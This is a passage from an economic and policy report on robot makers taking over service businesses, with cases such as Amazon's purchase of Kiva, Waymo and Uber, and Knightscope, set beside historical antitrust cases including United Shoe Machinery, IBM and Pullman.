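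In *Building a full-stack robotics company in the age of large AI models*, Nag Murty, founder of the landscaping-robot company Electric Sheep, describes buying established landscaping firms, partly with borrowed money, and using robots to raise their profit margins. The company's stated aim was to "consolidate the whole industry and capture all the value for ourselves". The firms bring in steady revenue and supply data for training the robots. Electric Sheep had tried renting out its robots, but customers expected reliable service before the machines were ready. With its own crews, it could use unpolished robots and improve them on the job.

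This is good evidence of what some vendors want, but weak evidence that the plan works. In support, Compound says that SpaceX, Intuitive Surgical, DJI and AutoStore are basically the only robotics companies to have achieved operating margins above 20 percent (before interest, tax and depreciation). But Intuitive supplies surgical robots to hospitals, DJI mostly sells drones, and AutoStore supplies warehouse systems to other companies. All four closely control the design of their products, but only SpaceX earns much of its money by running the service itself.

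### Where integration is likely, and when it does harm

The clearest sign that a vendor will move into cleaning is that it can run a site with less overhead than the firms already there. Its overhead is most likely to be lower where sites are similar, one remote supervisor can watch many robots, and few jobs need a person on site. Other signs are long contracts at low rents, cleaning firms that won't pay what the robots save them, and investors willing to fund years of expansion. A vendor that earns most of its revenue from cleaning firms has more to lose by competing with them, at least while they can switch to another supplier.

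A shortage of robots could also lead vendors and service firms to merge. Hart and Tirole show that when supplies are scarce, a firm may merge with a supplier to be served ahead of its competitors. That merger may prompt the remaining firms to look for suppliers to merge with too.

Integration is most likely to harm customers if the vendor has a much better or cheaper robot than anyone else and many outside firms depend on it. Hart and Tirole recommend particular scrutiny of mergers where the companies are unusually efficient or large, or did a lot of business with outsiders. A vendor's purchase of a guard company is therefore more worrying if the vendor also rented robots to 50 other guard companies than if it supplied only the one it bought. The danger could be greater for general-purpose robots than for floor scrubbers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of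 Foundation Models*, expect the market for the most capable AI models to tend towards monopoly, with intense competition among weaker ones. The market for software that controls robots might develop the same way.

Besanson proposes that authorities step in when four conditions hold together: customers depend heavily on the supplier, the supplier competes with them, switching is expensive, and measurements show that customers get worse service. For robots, an inspector could compare repair times, software versions and hours of downtime for the same model in the vendor's own buildings and in its renters' buildings. A gap that opens soon after the vendor starts cleaning and persists across many sites would be much stronger evidence than a single slow repair, which could be due to a general parts shortage.

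Harm to small firms is easier to see than harm to customers, and can occur without it. When a sole vendor with overhead of $3 takes over the cleaning, the small firms lose their business, but building managers still pay about $25. The price is capped there only because other firms could go back to human labour. If those firms close and their cleaners leave the trade, the vendor could charge more.

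## What happened when robot makers or their owners took over the service?

Few robot makers have yet combined with a business that does the work their robots do. The oldest case, in warehouses, dates from 2012, so we can see what happened to a firm that lost its supplier. The cases in ride-hailing, security and home cleaning are newer, some only months old.

### Amazon keeps Kiva's robots for itself

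Kiva Systems made robots that carried shelf units to workers, who picked and packed the goods without walking the aisles. Kiva was the only company supplying such robots to online retailers, according to TechTarget's *How Amazon launched the warehouse robotics industry*. Amazon bought Kiva in March 2012 for $775 million.

After Amazon bought Kiva, Kiva first said it would keep selling to other companies. But it soon became clear that Amazon was taking everything Kiva produced, according to *The technology gap left by Amazon's acquisition of Kiva Systems* (Tobe, 2016). Outside customers could keep using their robots until their contracts ended. In April 2015 Amazon stopped supporting these customers' robots and encouraged companies that wanted Kiva robots to let Amazon store and ship their goods instead. This is close to the refusal to supply that foreclosure theory describes, except that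 a user of the robots had bought their maker.

Amazon may not have been trying to weaken its rivals, though Kiva's outside customers lost their robots whatever Amazon's motive. The Daily Herald's *How Amazon triggered a robot arms race* reports that Amazon's head of operations estimated the robots cut operating costs by about 20 percent, and that Deutsche Bank put the saving at $22 million for each new warehouse. At that rate, savings at 35 warehouses would repay the purchase price. In 2016 Amazon had about 30,000 of the robots but around 100 distribution centres still had none, so it could probably have used every robot Kiva built. This fits Hart and Tirole's prediction that a firm may buy the supplier of a scarce input to get its own orders filled first.

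### Quiet Logistics builds its own robot

Quiet Logistics shipped online orders for brands such as Zara and Bonobos from two warehouses in Massachusetts, and had built its software around Kiva's robots. Its co-founder Bruce Welty once told his board, almost as a joke, "we'd really be screwed if Amazon bought this company". Amazon later bought Kiva, and in 2014 Amazon told Quiet that it would lose the robots when its agreement expired. Welty and his business partner looked for a replacement and found none.

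They hired engineers and had a prototype within a year. Within two years they had working robots and had spun off the project as Locus Robotics, which raised $8 million in May 2016. The Locus robot does less than Kiva's. It drives to a worker in the aisles and shows on a touchscreen which item to put in its bin, so people still take goods from the shelves but walk much less. The Daily Herald reported that the new warehouse robots differed from Kiva's partly because of patents.

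The length of the gap depended on the customer. An American company that wanted its first robots of this kind had to wait about four years, from 2012 until several start-ups were ready in 2016. Existing Kiva customers had a shorter gap because they kept their robots until their contracts ran out. Buyers elsewhere may have had more choice. By April 2016 the Indian company GreyOrange was selling a system that Tobe calls strikingly similar to Kiva's, and Swisslog was selling another, but only in Europe. As with industrial arms, buyers got little benefit from robots that nobody sold locally.

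There is no good evidence that the new suppliers served small warehouses early on. Locus arranged its first outside trials with three major retailers, and GreyOrange's customers included India's largest online shops. Quiet had only two warehouses, but it had well-known clients and enough money to employ a team of roboticists, so most small warehouses couldn't have followed its example. But Walmart, Macy's and Target had not yet installed robots widely in 2016 either, so small warehouses had fallen further behind Amazon than behind everyone else.

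More suppliers followed, some of them founded by former Kiva employees. The e-commerce company Shopify bought one of these, 6 River Systems, for $450 million in 2019 to improve its own fulfilment centres. By then, warehouse operators who feared losing one supplier could turn to others, but Amazon had kept its lead. Around 2020 it had more than 200,000 mobile robots, and an ABI Research analyst quoted by TechTarget estimated that nearly half of the world's mobile robots were in its warehouses.

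A company that buys a robotics firm can also take its technology off the market without offering a competing service. In 2013 Google bought Industrial Perception, a start-up whose software helped robots recognise and grasp unfamiliar objects. Erik Nieves, a robotics executive quoted by Tobe, said the technology then disappeared from view, which had held back robots for unloading lorries and picking single items. Quiet had been able to copy a product it had used for years, but Industrial Perception's was still at an early stage, so no customer could do the same.

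### Waymo, with and without Uber

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in driverless cars. In San Francisco it runs the whole service and takes bookings through its own app. In Austin and Atlanta it supplies cars to Uber, and passengers book through Uber's app.

Waymo provides the cars under both arrangements, but other companies help look after them. In September 2024, Waymo and Uber announced that in Austin and Atlanta, Uber would clean and repair the cars and run the depots, while Waymo would remain responsible for the driving system and roadside assistance. In December 2024, Waymo chose Moove, a fleet-management company, to run its depots and charging equipment in Phoenix and Miami. Robotaxis therefore create new service work, but Waymo gave these contracts to companies that can manage a whole city's fleet.

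Early in 2026 Waymo was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week and expected to pass a million by the end of the year, according to Quartz. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025) used credit-card data and found that Waymo took just over 14 percent of what San Franciscans spent on ride-hailing in January 2025. Uber's share had fallen from 63 percent at the end of 2023 to under 55, and Lyft's from 35 to 31. Waymo's total trips quadrupled during 2025, so its share of the city has probably risen since.

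Uber and Lyft were the only two companies in San Francisco's ride-hailing market until a robot vendor entered. Its entry lowered the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, from about 5,200 to 4,200.

### Did Waymo take rides from Uber?

Uber's market share can fall even if it loses no customers. Suppose San Franciscans spent $100 on rides at the end of 2023, with $63 going to Uber, $35 to Lyft and $2 to Waymo. If Waymo then gained $15 of entirely new business, Uber's share would fall to 55 percent and Lyft's to 30, while Waymo's would rise to 15. The actual shares changed in almost exactly this way, so we can't tell from them whether Waymo's rides were new or taken from its competitors.

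Tracking individual customers gives a better answer. Earnest Analytics found that the average Uber customer spent $189 with Uber in the quarter before first using Waymo and $174 a year after, but some of them might have spent less anyway. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to compare people who started using Waymo in the second half of 2025 with Uber customers in the same three markets who never did. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent among the Waymo users and 13.2 percent among the others. Over the same period, the Waymo users' total trips on Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose by 11 percent, from 22.8 to 25.3 per person per half-year, while the others' total fell from 12.9 to 11.4.

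These figures suggest that Waymo mostly added new rides and took few from Uber, but the comparison includes only 268 Waymo users, who had been unusually heavy Uber customers and chose to try Waymo. Their use of Uber might have grown if Waymo hadn't existed. The customers in Earnest's data, for example, had increased their spending on Uber by 7.2 percent in the year before their first Waymo ride. If YipitData's group was also on course to use Uber more, Waymo took rides from Uber that the comparison doesn't count.

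Waymo has not won passengers by being cheap. The price-comparison company Obi collected these San Francisco Bay Area figures, which The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* published early in 2026:

| Service | Average fare | Change since April 2025 | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | −3.6% | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $17.47 | +12% | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | +7% | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla, with human drivers | $8.17 | – | 15.3 minutes |

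The fare gap between Waymo and Uber shrank from about $4.80 to $2.20, and increases in Uber's fares accounted for nearly three-quarters of the change. So far there is little sign of a price war. One may come later, since S&P Global projects that robotaxi rides will eventually cost over 60 percent less than rides with a human driver. It expects robotaxis to provide about 10 percent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and as many trips as human drivers around 2041.

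### What drivers lose

If a passenger switches from an Uber driver to a Waymo car, the driver loses all the pay for that ride, whichever app the passenger uses. Uber loses the booking in San Francisco, but in Austin it keeps the passenger and earns something from the Waymo ride. Uber could therefore gain from robotaxis even as its drivers lose income. The drivers are the small businesses in this market, and many have car loans to repay. They can't respond by renting a Waymo car, because Waymo supplies cars to Uber but not to individual drivers.

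The evidence that robotaxis have harmed drivers is suggestive at best. Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings, studied five metropolitan areas with robotaxis. Drivers there completed 5.3 percent fewer trips per hour in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, compared with a fall of 2.6 percent nationally. For a driver who used to complete two trips an hour, the extra decline is about one trip in every 18 hours of work. Pay per trip rose in most of these places, but hourly base pay fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Quartz notes that Gridwise says it can't attribute these changes to robotaxis, because local demand and the apps' pricing also affect trips and pay.

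In a second set of earnings data, from the Solo app, which covers both ride-hailing and delivery workers, average hourly earnings fell by 2 percent nationally in 2025, from $17.41 to $17.06. The largest fall among the big cities, nearly 8 percent, was in Denver, where Waymo had not yet opened. In Atlanta, where Uber's customers can get Waymo cars, earnings rose by about 1 percent. Something other than Waymo was clearly pushing pay down in 2025, and at that stage it probably had a larger effect than Waymo did.

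### Knightscope buys a guard company

Knightscope, which makes patrol robots in California, lacks the money that would let Amazon or Alphabet run a service at a loss for years. It reported a 2025 loss of $33.8 million on revenue of $11.3 million, or about $3 for every dollar of sales. On 27 February 2026 it bought Event Risk, which supplies armed and unarmed guards across the United States, for about $18 million in cash, shares and later payments.

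Knightscope bought Event Risk to qualify for contracts with large customers. Many of them invite bids only from licensed guard companies that can send someone when an alarm goes off, and they often disqualify companies that sell only technology, according to Knightscope (2026). The purchase gave Knightscope the licences and a list of corporate clients. It can now offer robots, monitoring and guards under one contract, and it says it will consider buying more companies.

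The robot maker Knightscope bought Event Risk, a guard company with more revenue than its own. Event Risk brought in about $2.4 million in its first month under Knightscope. At that rate, it would bring in roughly $29 million a year, two and a half times Knightscope's 2025 revenue, and would have provided around four-fifths of the group's $8.7 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The purchase also makes the company's growth figures hard to interpret. Revenue in the first quarter was 106 percent higher than a year earlier, but Knightscope's *CEO Letter · Q1 2026* (2026) puts the rise at 39 percent on a like-for-like basis. Even that figure includes a jump in sales of emergency phones and similar devices, which supply problems had delayed. Knightscope's published figures suggest that, excluding the guards, service revenue, which includes robot rental, fell from about $2.1 million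 to $1.8 million.

Guards haven't made Knightscope profitable. The company reported that it lost $11.8 million in the third quarter and that its cash had fallen to $6.8 million by the end of September. On 2 December it announced cuts of about $24 million a year and a target of using less than $5 million of cash a quarter in its operations. At $5 million a quarter, the September balance would last about four months without new funding. Knightscope's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its official report for the first quarter, had already disclosed its auditor's substantial doubt about its ability to stay in business. The same filing shows accumulated losses of $237.3 million but only about $4.6 million of debt, so a press report that the company is $273 million in debt is probably a mix-up with its losses.

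### How well do patrol robots work?

Demand for robots to replace guards has been limited. Proof News, a non-profit news organisation, found 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Most of the cancelled deployments were Knightscope's, according to the investigation, which 404 Media published as *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*.

Dublin, Ohio, ended a planned two-year trial of a Knightscope robot after less than ten months, during which it patrolled a park without identifying any crimes. At San Antonio's airport, a robot struggled to scan badges, find its way around and respond to door alarms. After a month's test, the airport turned down a one-year lease for $21,000, about half the average American guard's annual earnings. Its refusal at that price suggests that the obstacle was the robot's limited abilities.

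These 21 cases are not a fair sample, because Proof News found them partly through news coverage, which favours public places and failures. Knightscope had 434 clients in early 2026, although some buy only its emergency phones or guards. Still, the cases help to explain why the company needed a guard business, and they mean that small guard firms have had little to fear from its robots so far. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a guard firm near Dublin, told Proof News that calming a tense situation takes a human touch.

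### Asylon works through Securitas

Asylon, an American company that makes security drones and adapts robot dogs bought from Boston Dynamics, instead supplies robots to a guard firm that keeps its own clients. In October 2026 it announced a five-year, $17 million contract with Securitas, one of the largest guard firms in the world. Koetsier (2026), in *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever*, reports that the contract covers 26 robotic systems for a single operator of critical infrastructure.

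Securitas is paying Asylon to run the robots as well as supply them. Asylon's chief executive, Damon Henry, described the company as a "fully managed service provider" in an interview for *Biggest robot security deal ever?* (Koetsier, 2026). The robots patrol automatically, and Asylon's staff watch from a control room day and night. Asylon says its staff check every alert before anyone responds. Asylon therefore does much of the work of a full-service operator, but leaves the client relationship and the human guards to Securitas.

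The contract works out at about $131,000 a year for each system. Staffing one post around the clock takes a little over four full-time guards, who cost about $168,000 a year at average American pay. A robot system is therefore cheaper than a permanent guard post only if it replaces most of the guards' work. Asylon's robots are meant to work alongside guards, and Henry presents them mainly as a way to cover long fences and rough ground that people and fixed cameras can't watch properly.

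Koetsier also reports that crime indices fell by 13 percent at some of Asylon's logistics customers. Without figures for similar sites that had no robots, we cannot tell how much of the fall was due to Asylon.

Other robot makers are also seeking out guard firms. The American company FieldAI (2026) announced a partnership with Certis, Singapore's leading security firm. The Swiss start-up Ascento supplies patrol robots to the German firm WISAG, according to Euro Security's *WISAG Sicherheit & Service cooperates with Ascento* (2025). A large guard firm that no longer trusts Knightscope, because Knightscope now sells guard services too, can turn to another robot maker. But these partnerships are all with big companies, and a vendor might not offer the same terms to a family firm with a dozen guards.

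### Home cleaning by remote control

Gatsby and Tau Robotics both clean homes in San Francisco with humanoid robots, but they occupy different places in the supply chain. Gatsby is a service firm that makes no robots, so it depends on vendors for them. Tau sells cleaning directly to households for $30 an hour.

People still do a large part of the company's work because current AI can't fully control a humanoid by itself, according to Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch. An hour of cleaning probably takes close to an hour of a remote operator's attention, unless one operator can look after several robots. Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* lists, among the facts still missing, how often operators step in, how long a job takes and which tasks the company refuses.

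It is also unclear how much Gatsby relies on remote operators. But Figure's test results suggest that humanoids still fail often in unfamiliar homes, so any company that sends them there probably needs people ready to take over or finish the job.

The number of robots per operator largely decides whether such a business can make money. Suppose an operator costs $20 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration:

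| Robots per operator | Operator's cost per robot-hour | Left from Tau's $30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $10 |
| 2 | $10 | $20 |
| 4 | $5 | $25 |

With one robot per operator, the remaining $10 has to cover the robot, its transport, insurance and finding customers. Tau would then have the usual wage bill of a cleaning company plus the cost of an expensive machine. It would have an advantage over an ordinary cleaning firm only when one operator could handle several robots at once. Until then, its main gain may be training data.

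The hourly price is also a poor guide to the cost of a job unless the robot works about as fast as a person. If it takes twice as long, a customer pays $60 for what a human cleaner would do in an hour. Koch says that vacuuming works well and that wiping a kitchen counter is "doable". Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that these robots can do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house. He also warns that promotional videos can hide a human operator or a room prepared in advance.

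Security robots need less human labour than home-cleaning robots because patrolling a fence is easier than tidying a bedroom. Asylon's staff mostly assess what the robot has seen, while Tau's operators have to control their robot's actions. One person can probably supervise many patrol robots, which makes security easier than home cleaning for a vendor to run remotely. But someone still has to respond in person to genuine alarms. Asylon relies on guard firms for this, and Knightscope bought one.

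### Customers, alternatives and closures

| Case | Who deals with the final customer | Could rival firms get robots elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Kiva | Amazon | Hardly at all in the United States until about 2016 |
| Waymo in San Francisco | Waymo | Yes for Uber, which has other robotaxi partners; not for individual drivers |
| Waymo in Austin and Atlanta | Uber | As in San Francisco |
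| Knightscope | Knightscope, through its own guards | Yes, at least for large guard firms |
| Asylon | Securitas | Yes, at least for large guard firms |
| Tau | Tau | Probably, but none yet cleans homes reliably |
| Gatsby | Gatsby | Gatsby can itself change makers |

Only Amazon left rival firms without a comparable robot. It could do so because Kiva had no competitor, but its refusal to supply rivals gave engineers and investors a reason to develop alternatives. That took about four years, and Kiva's robot was a fairly simple machine that moved shelves around a closed building. A robot that depends on years of driving data or a superior control model might take much longer to replace.

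The service firms that kept their customers had something the vendor lacked, such as Uber's passengers or Securitas's long-standing clients and on-site guards. But Waymo operated without Uber in San Francisco, so a large customer base is not a lasting defence against a vendor that can pay to build its own. Licences are an even weaker defence, since Knightscope, a loss-making company, could still buy a firm that held them.

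None of the four cases includes a documented closure of a small firm. That is roughly what one would expect in security and home cleaning, where the robots do too little of the work and the companies are too new. The lack of evidence is less reassuring for warehouses and ride-hailing. Quiet Logistics is famous because it found a replacement for its Kiva robots. A warehouse that lost its Kiva robots and then its clients would have attracted much less attention. Drivers who quit because the pay is too low don't usually appear in lists of failed businesses either.

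The small firms most at risk may be those that no robot vendor is trying to replace. Securitas can now offer robot patrols when it bids for a large site, and a local guard firm may not be able to. The local firm could lose the contract to Securitas even if the robot vendor Asylon never employs a guard.

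## How did past governments treat machine makers with this power?

A vendor that rents robots to every guard firm on the same terms has little reason to care which firm wins a contract, but one that also employs guards wants to win contracts itself. American courts and Congress dealt with both kinds of machine maker in the twentieth century. The United Shoe Machinery Corporation rented machines to more than a thousand competing shoe manufacturers and made no shoes itself. IBM, Pullman and the parent company of Boeing made machines and also used them to run services. If this difference matters, United should have treated its small customers alike, and the other three should have favoured their own businesses.

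### United Shoe's leases

United began in 1899 as a merger of leading shoe-machinery makers. *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall and Elzinga, 2002) reports that by 1949 United had supplied 91 percent of the major machines in American shoe factories and 74 percent of the minor ones. A factory might need as many as 100 different machines. United offered more than 300 types but would not sell the most complicated and important ones, which factories had to lease.

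*United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1953), a judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, includes the full text of United's standard ten-year lease. For a machine that prepared the back of a shoe for its heel, a manufacturer paid $1.50 a month plus three-eighths of a cent for each pair of shoes. If it made fewer than 4,000 pairs in a month, it paid up to $6 more. A factory making 10,000 pairs therefore paid $39, or 0.39 cents a pair, and one making 2,000 paid $12, or 0.6 cents a pair. United waived the extra charge in four months of each year. The lessee owed $675 if fire destroyed the machine, so a small firm got expensive equipment for very little money up front.

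United could attach a counter to each machine, and the lessee had to send a monthly record of its work to Boston. United's 828 travelling mechanics repaired leased machines without a separate charge and advised factories on how to make better shoes. Like a vendor that maintains rented robots, United learned a lot from its customers' factories, and the court found that this helped its research.

These terms made it easy to start a shoe business. An earlier court had noted in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Co. of New Jersey* (1915) that leasing let people of "small and moderate means" become manufacturers. In 1950 about 1,300 of the country's 1,440 shoe factories could make no more than 3,000 pairs a day, and many of the largest manufacturers had started small on United's leases. Firms that used the same machines and process paid nearly the same amount per pair. Hardly any manufacturer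 complained at the trial, though the judge, Charles Wyzanski, acknowledged that some might have been afraid to.

Free repairs put some factories at a disadvantage, because an efficient factory near a United branch paid the same as a distant, badly run one that needed a mechanic far more often.

### How the leases kept out other machine makers

The lease required a factory to use each machine for all the work the machine could do. United didn't enforce this clause if the factory did the work by hand, but did enforce it if the factory used a competitor's machine. United's president testified that the clause deterred factories from using competitors' machines.

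Returning a machine early also cost more if the replacement came from a competitor. A factory that returned the heel machine with five years left on the lease paid a $150 return charge if it switched to another United machine. If it switched to a competitor's machine, it also owed half the remaining minimum payments, about $120, which brought the total to about $270.

Other barriers came from leasing itself. Because United repaired its own machines for free, almost no independent repair companies existed, and a new maker of complicated machines had to build a repair network before it could sell any. United sold none of its main machines, so factories couldn't buy them second-hand and competitors couldn't take one apart to study it.

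United also charged less where it had competition. At 1950 rates, it would recover ten years of costs in 2.2 years on a welt-sewing machine, which had virtually no competitor, and in six years on a sole-gluing machine, which competed with one from a smaller company called Compo. Overall, United's profits were ordinary, at about 10 percent of invested capital after tax. Shoe firms may have lost more from inventions that never reached them than from high rates. Compo's inventors had made the gluing process practical after United considered and rejected it.

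### The 1953 decree and the break-up

The government asked Wyzanski to split United into three companies. He refused, because United made almost all its machines in one factory. He also declined to ban leasing, since many small shoe firms could not have afforded to buy machines and would probably have closed.

Instead, he ordered United to offer for sale every type of machine it leased, on terms that didn't make leasing substantially more attractive than buying. New leases could last no more than five years, and a customer could leave after one year by paying at most three months' rent. United had to drop the full-use clause, charge separately for repairs, license its patents and treat customers of the same class alike. If it refused to supply someone, it had to prove to the court that it had good reason.

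Ten years later, Wyzanski (1967), in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corporation*, reviewed the results:

| | Around the time of the decree | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| United's share of the shoe-machinery market | About 85% | About 62% |
| United machines on lease in American factories | 91,000 | 26,000 |
| United's yearly revenue from leases and sales | $32 million (1955) | $24 million |

Fifty-six new machine makers had entered the market, most of them with a single type of machine. Shoe factories had bought 53,000 machines they used to lease, and so many machines had reached the second-hand market that a new shoe firm could start without getting any from United. But United still leased out about 90 percent of the new machines it shipped. The right to buy therefore helped small firms mainly by creating a supply of used machines.

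Crandall and Elzinga, who had both consulted for Microsoft on antitrust, doubt that the decree did any good. They cite evidence that United's average lease price rose between 1954 and 1963. They also note that the value of shoe machinery shipped was 1.2 percent of the value of shoes shipped in both 1954 and 1967, which suggests that machines didn't get cheaper. This is a weak test because the ratio measures spending, and it might not have changed if prices had fallen and factories had bought more machines.

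They suspect that United gave up market share on purpose, keeping its prices high so that competitors could survive and the court would not break it up. If so, judging a dominant vendor by its market share gives the vendor a reason to overcharge.

In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that the government was entitled to stronger measures if the decree had failed to restore competition. Justice Fortas wrote, "A decade is enough." Under the district court's *Supplemental Judgment* (1969), United agreed to sell off machine models that brought in $8.5 million a year, enough to cut its market share to a third or less. It also had to supply the buyers with parts for up to ten years, and for five years it could not offer equivalent machines unless it helped the buyers make them too.

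The break-up was never properly tested, because the American shoe industry went into steep decline soon afterwards. Small manufacturers had already been disappearing. Wyzanski counted 1,462 shoe firms in 1947 and 785 in his review, though the two counts may define a firm differently. Better access to machines didn't stop the decline in small shoe firms, though nobody has shown that the decree hurt them.

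### Were the leases efficient?

Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1990), in *The Leasing Monopolist*, argue that most of what United did was simply good business. They point out that a sale is a lease for the machine's whole life, so it should exclude competitors at least as much as a ten-year lease does. In their example, a monopolist can charge 20 for the use of a machine this year, but a competitor will offer the same for 10 next year. Customers who expect this will pay no more than 30 for the two years, whether they rent or buy. A monopolist that wants them to commit to its machine has to offer a lower price in return.

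This argument is weak where it assumes that the competitor will turn up next year. A new machine maker needs enough customers to cover its costs, and it may never start if most factories are already committed. Each factory that signs a long lease makes that outcome slightly more likely, but bears only a small part of the harm. Wiley and colleagues accept that a monopolist can sometimes get customers to shut out rivals at little cost to itself, but they don't think United did. They note, for example, that it charged departing customers less than their leases allowed.

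In 1972, the economist Ronald Coase proposed another motive for leasing. A monopolist that sells long-lasting machines at a high price will later want to cut the price to reach the remaining customers. The first customers foresee this and wait. If the monopolist rents out the machines instead, cutting the rent reduces its income from every customer, so it has a reason to keep the rent high. This might justify forcing a monopolist to sell. But Masten and Snyder (1993), in *United States versus United Shoe Machinery Corporation*, point out that United's ten-year leases don't fit Coase's theory, because a lease that long takes a customer out of the market for years, much as a sale does.

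Blair and Boylston (2004), in *United Shoe Machinery Revisited*, also conclude that United's practices mostly helped competition. They are probably right about leasing in general, which Wyzanski's decree left in place. The higher charge for switching to a competitor is much harder to defend. The district court found that United's need for revenue could not explain it, and United's own managers said it was meant as a deterrent.

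### IBM and the service bureaus

IBM rented out punched-card machines and, later, computers. It also ran service bureaus, offices that charged other businesses to process their payrolls, accounts and statistics. Independent bureaus did the same work, often on machines rented from IBM. They were in the same position as a cleaning firm that rents robots from a vendor with its own cleaning crews.

The government sued IBM in 1952, and they settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. Like United, IBM had to offer its machines for sale on terms that didn't make renting substantially more attractive. For ten years, any lease longer than a year had to let the customer leave at short notice after the first year. IBM also had to sell parts to people who owned its machines or repaired them for a living.

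The decree let IBM stay in the service bureau business, but only through a separate subsidiary, the Service Bureau Corporation. The subsidiary could not use IBM's name. It had to keep its own accounts and set prices that covered its costs, so that IBM couldn't use rental income to undercut independent bureaus. IBM had to supply the subsidiary with machines on the same terms as competing bureaus. A regulator might impose similar rules on a robot vendor that both rents out scrubbers and cleans buildings.

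Most customers went on renting, as Wiley and colleagues note. But because IBM had to offer its machines for sale, independent leasing companies in the 1960s could buy IBM computers and rent them out for less than IBM charged.

The effect on service bureaus is harder to judge. Independent companies such as Automatic Data Processing, which handled payrolls, grew quickly in the years after the decree. But computing was also becoming much cheaper, and demand for it would have grown under any rules. The settlement also did not establish how badly IBM had treated independent bureaus before 1956, because the case never went to trial. IBM left the business in 1973, when it sold the subsidiary to a competitor, Control Data, to settle a private antitrust suit. Crandall and Elzinga studied ten decrees of this kind, including IBM's, and conclude that some had no effect other than their legal costs and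 that others probably left consumers worse off.

### Pullman's sleeping cars

Pullman supplied American railways with sleeping cars and the staff to run them, and an associated company built the cars. Between 1867 and 1899 it took over every competitor that hadn't already closed or sold out to someone else. *United States v. Pullman Co* (Goodrich, 1943), the opinion that found Pullman guilty of monopolisation, describes how the company kept its position for the next 40 years.

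Most contracts gave Pullman the exclusive right to supply a railway's sleeping cars. Until 1920 they typically ran for 15 to 25 years, and they ended at different times, so Pullman could bargain with one railway at a time. Its most important restriction was that it would staff only its own cars. Several manufacturers could have built sleeping cars, but a railway that bought one had nobody to run it. Pullman eventually agreed to run some of the lightweight cars that the Burlington and the Santa Fe bought from the Budd company, but then made clear that it would supply all such cars itself in future.

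Pullman was therefore excluding other *makers* of sleeping cars. A robot vendor that won most of a city's cleaning contracts could do the same to other robot makers, because few independent cleaning firms would be left to buy from them. Pullman also harmed the railways by resisting their requests for lightweight cars and making them pay three-quarters of the cost of air conditioning.

A railway could in theory have run its own sleeping cars, but new ones cost about $80,000 each and demand was very seasonal. The Florida East Coast Railway needed 319 cars at the height of its season and 28 in the quietest months, while the Boston & Maine needed 173 in summer and 54 in winter. Pullman could move the same cars between north and south as the seasons changed, which gave it a real cost advantage that any remedy had to preserve.

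Pullman proposed to end its exclusive contracts and buy cars on the open market. In *United States v. Pullman Co* (1944), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania decided that this wouldn't be enough and that the car-building and car-operating businesses should have separate owners. Its final judgment, *United States v. The Pullman Company* (1944), made the parent company choose which business to sell. Neither business could own shares in the other, share its directors or enter its trade. The operating company also had to run any safe car that a railway owned, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and lend cars from its pool for busy seasons, even to railways that otherwise ran their own.

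Pullman's parent company kept the factories. The factories lost little by the split, because sleeping cars had been only about 15 percent of their business before the war, according to a partial dissent in *United States v. Pullman Co*. A group of railways bought the operating company in 1947, after a tied vote in the U.S. Supreme Court let the lower court's judgment stand (*United States v. Pullman Company*, 1947).

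Budd and other manufacturers built many sleeping cars after the war. The order removed a clear obstacle for them, but the dissent had expected a large market for new cars in any case, so we can't attribute all of this production to the order. It brought no competition in running the cars, since one company still ran nearly all of them, now on behalf of its customers. Travellers then switched to driving and flying, and Pullman stopped running sleeping cars at the end of 1968. There is no reliable evidence on how the separation affected fares.

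### Aircraft makers and airlines

By the early 1930s a single group, United Aircraft and Transport, owned Boeing, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and the airline that became United Air Lines. In 1933 Boeing introduced the 247, a fast all-metal airliner, and reserved the first 60 for its sister airline. A competing airline, TWA, didn't want to wait and had asked other manufacturers for an alternative. Douglas responded with the DC-1 and then the larger DC-2, which entered service with TWA in May 1934 and was a better aircraft than the 247. TWA had helped bring a new supplier into the market, as Quiet Logistics did after it lost Kiva's robots.

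Congress stepped in a few weeks later, though mainly for a different reason. At Senate hearings, the Post Office and the large airlines had been accused of sharing out air-mail routes in private meetings. The Air Mail Act of June 1934 barred any company with an air-mail contract from owning a stake in other aviation businesses after the end of that year. It also banned shared directors and officers. An airline could have kept its factory by giving up the mail, but mail payments were too important to the large airlines. United Aircraft and Transport split into an airline and two manufacturing companies, one of them Boeing.

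The separation meant that a manufacturer with a good aircraft could offer it to every airline, and United Air Lines soon began buying from Douglas. But it didn't lead to many manufacturers of similar size. By the end of the 1930s, Douglas aircraft carried most American airline passengers.

The DC-2 came before the Act, so it can't be credited to it. Fares fell during the 1930s, but cheaper and larger aircraft are a better explanation than the change of ownership. Some smaller airlines, including Delta and Braniff, won mail routes in 1934 because the scandal led to a new round of bidding, which coincided with the separation but was not part of it. From 1938 federal regulators limited any benefit the Act might have had for small airlines by controlling who could fly which routes and admitting no new major airline for 40 years.

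### Did serving customers change how the makers behaved?

Boeing reserved airliners for its affiliated airline, and Pullman refused to run Budd's cars. Both cases are good evidence that a machine maker that also runs a service favours itself. IBM's case is weaker evidence because no court made findings about its service bureaus.

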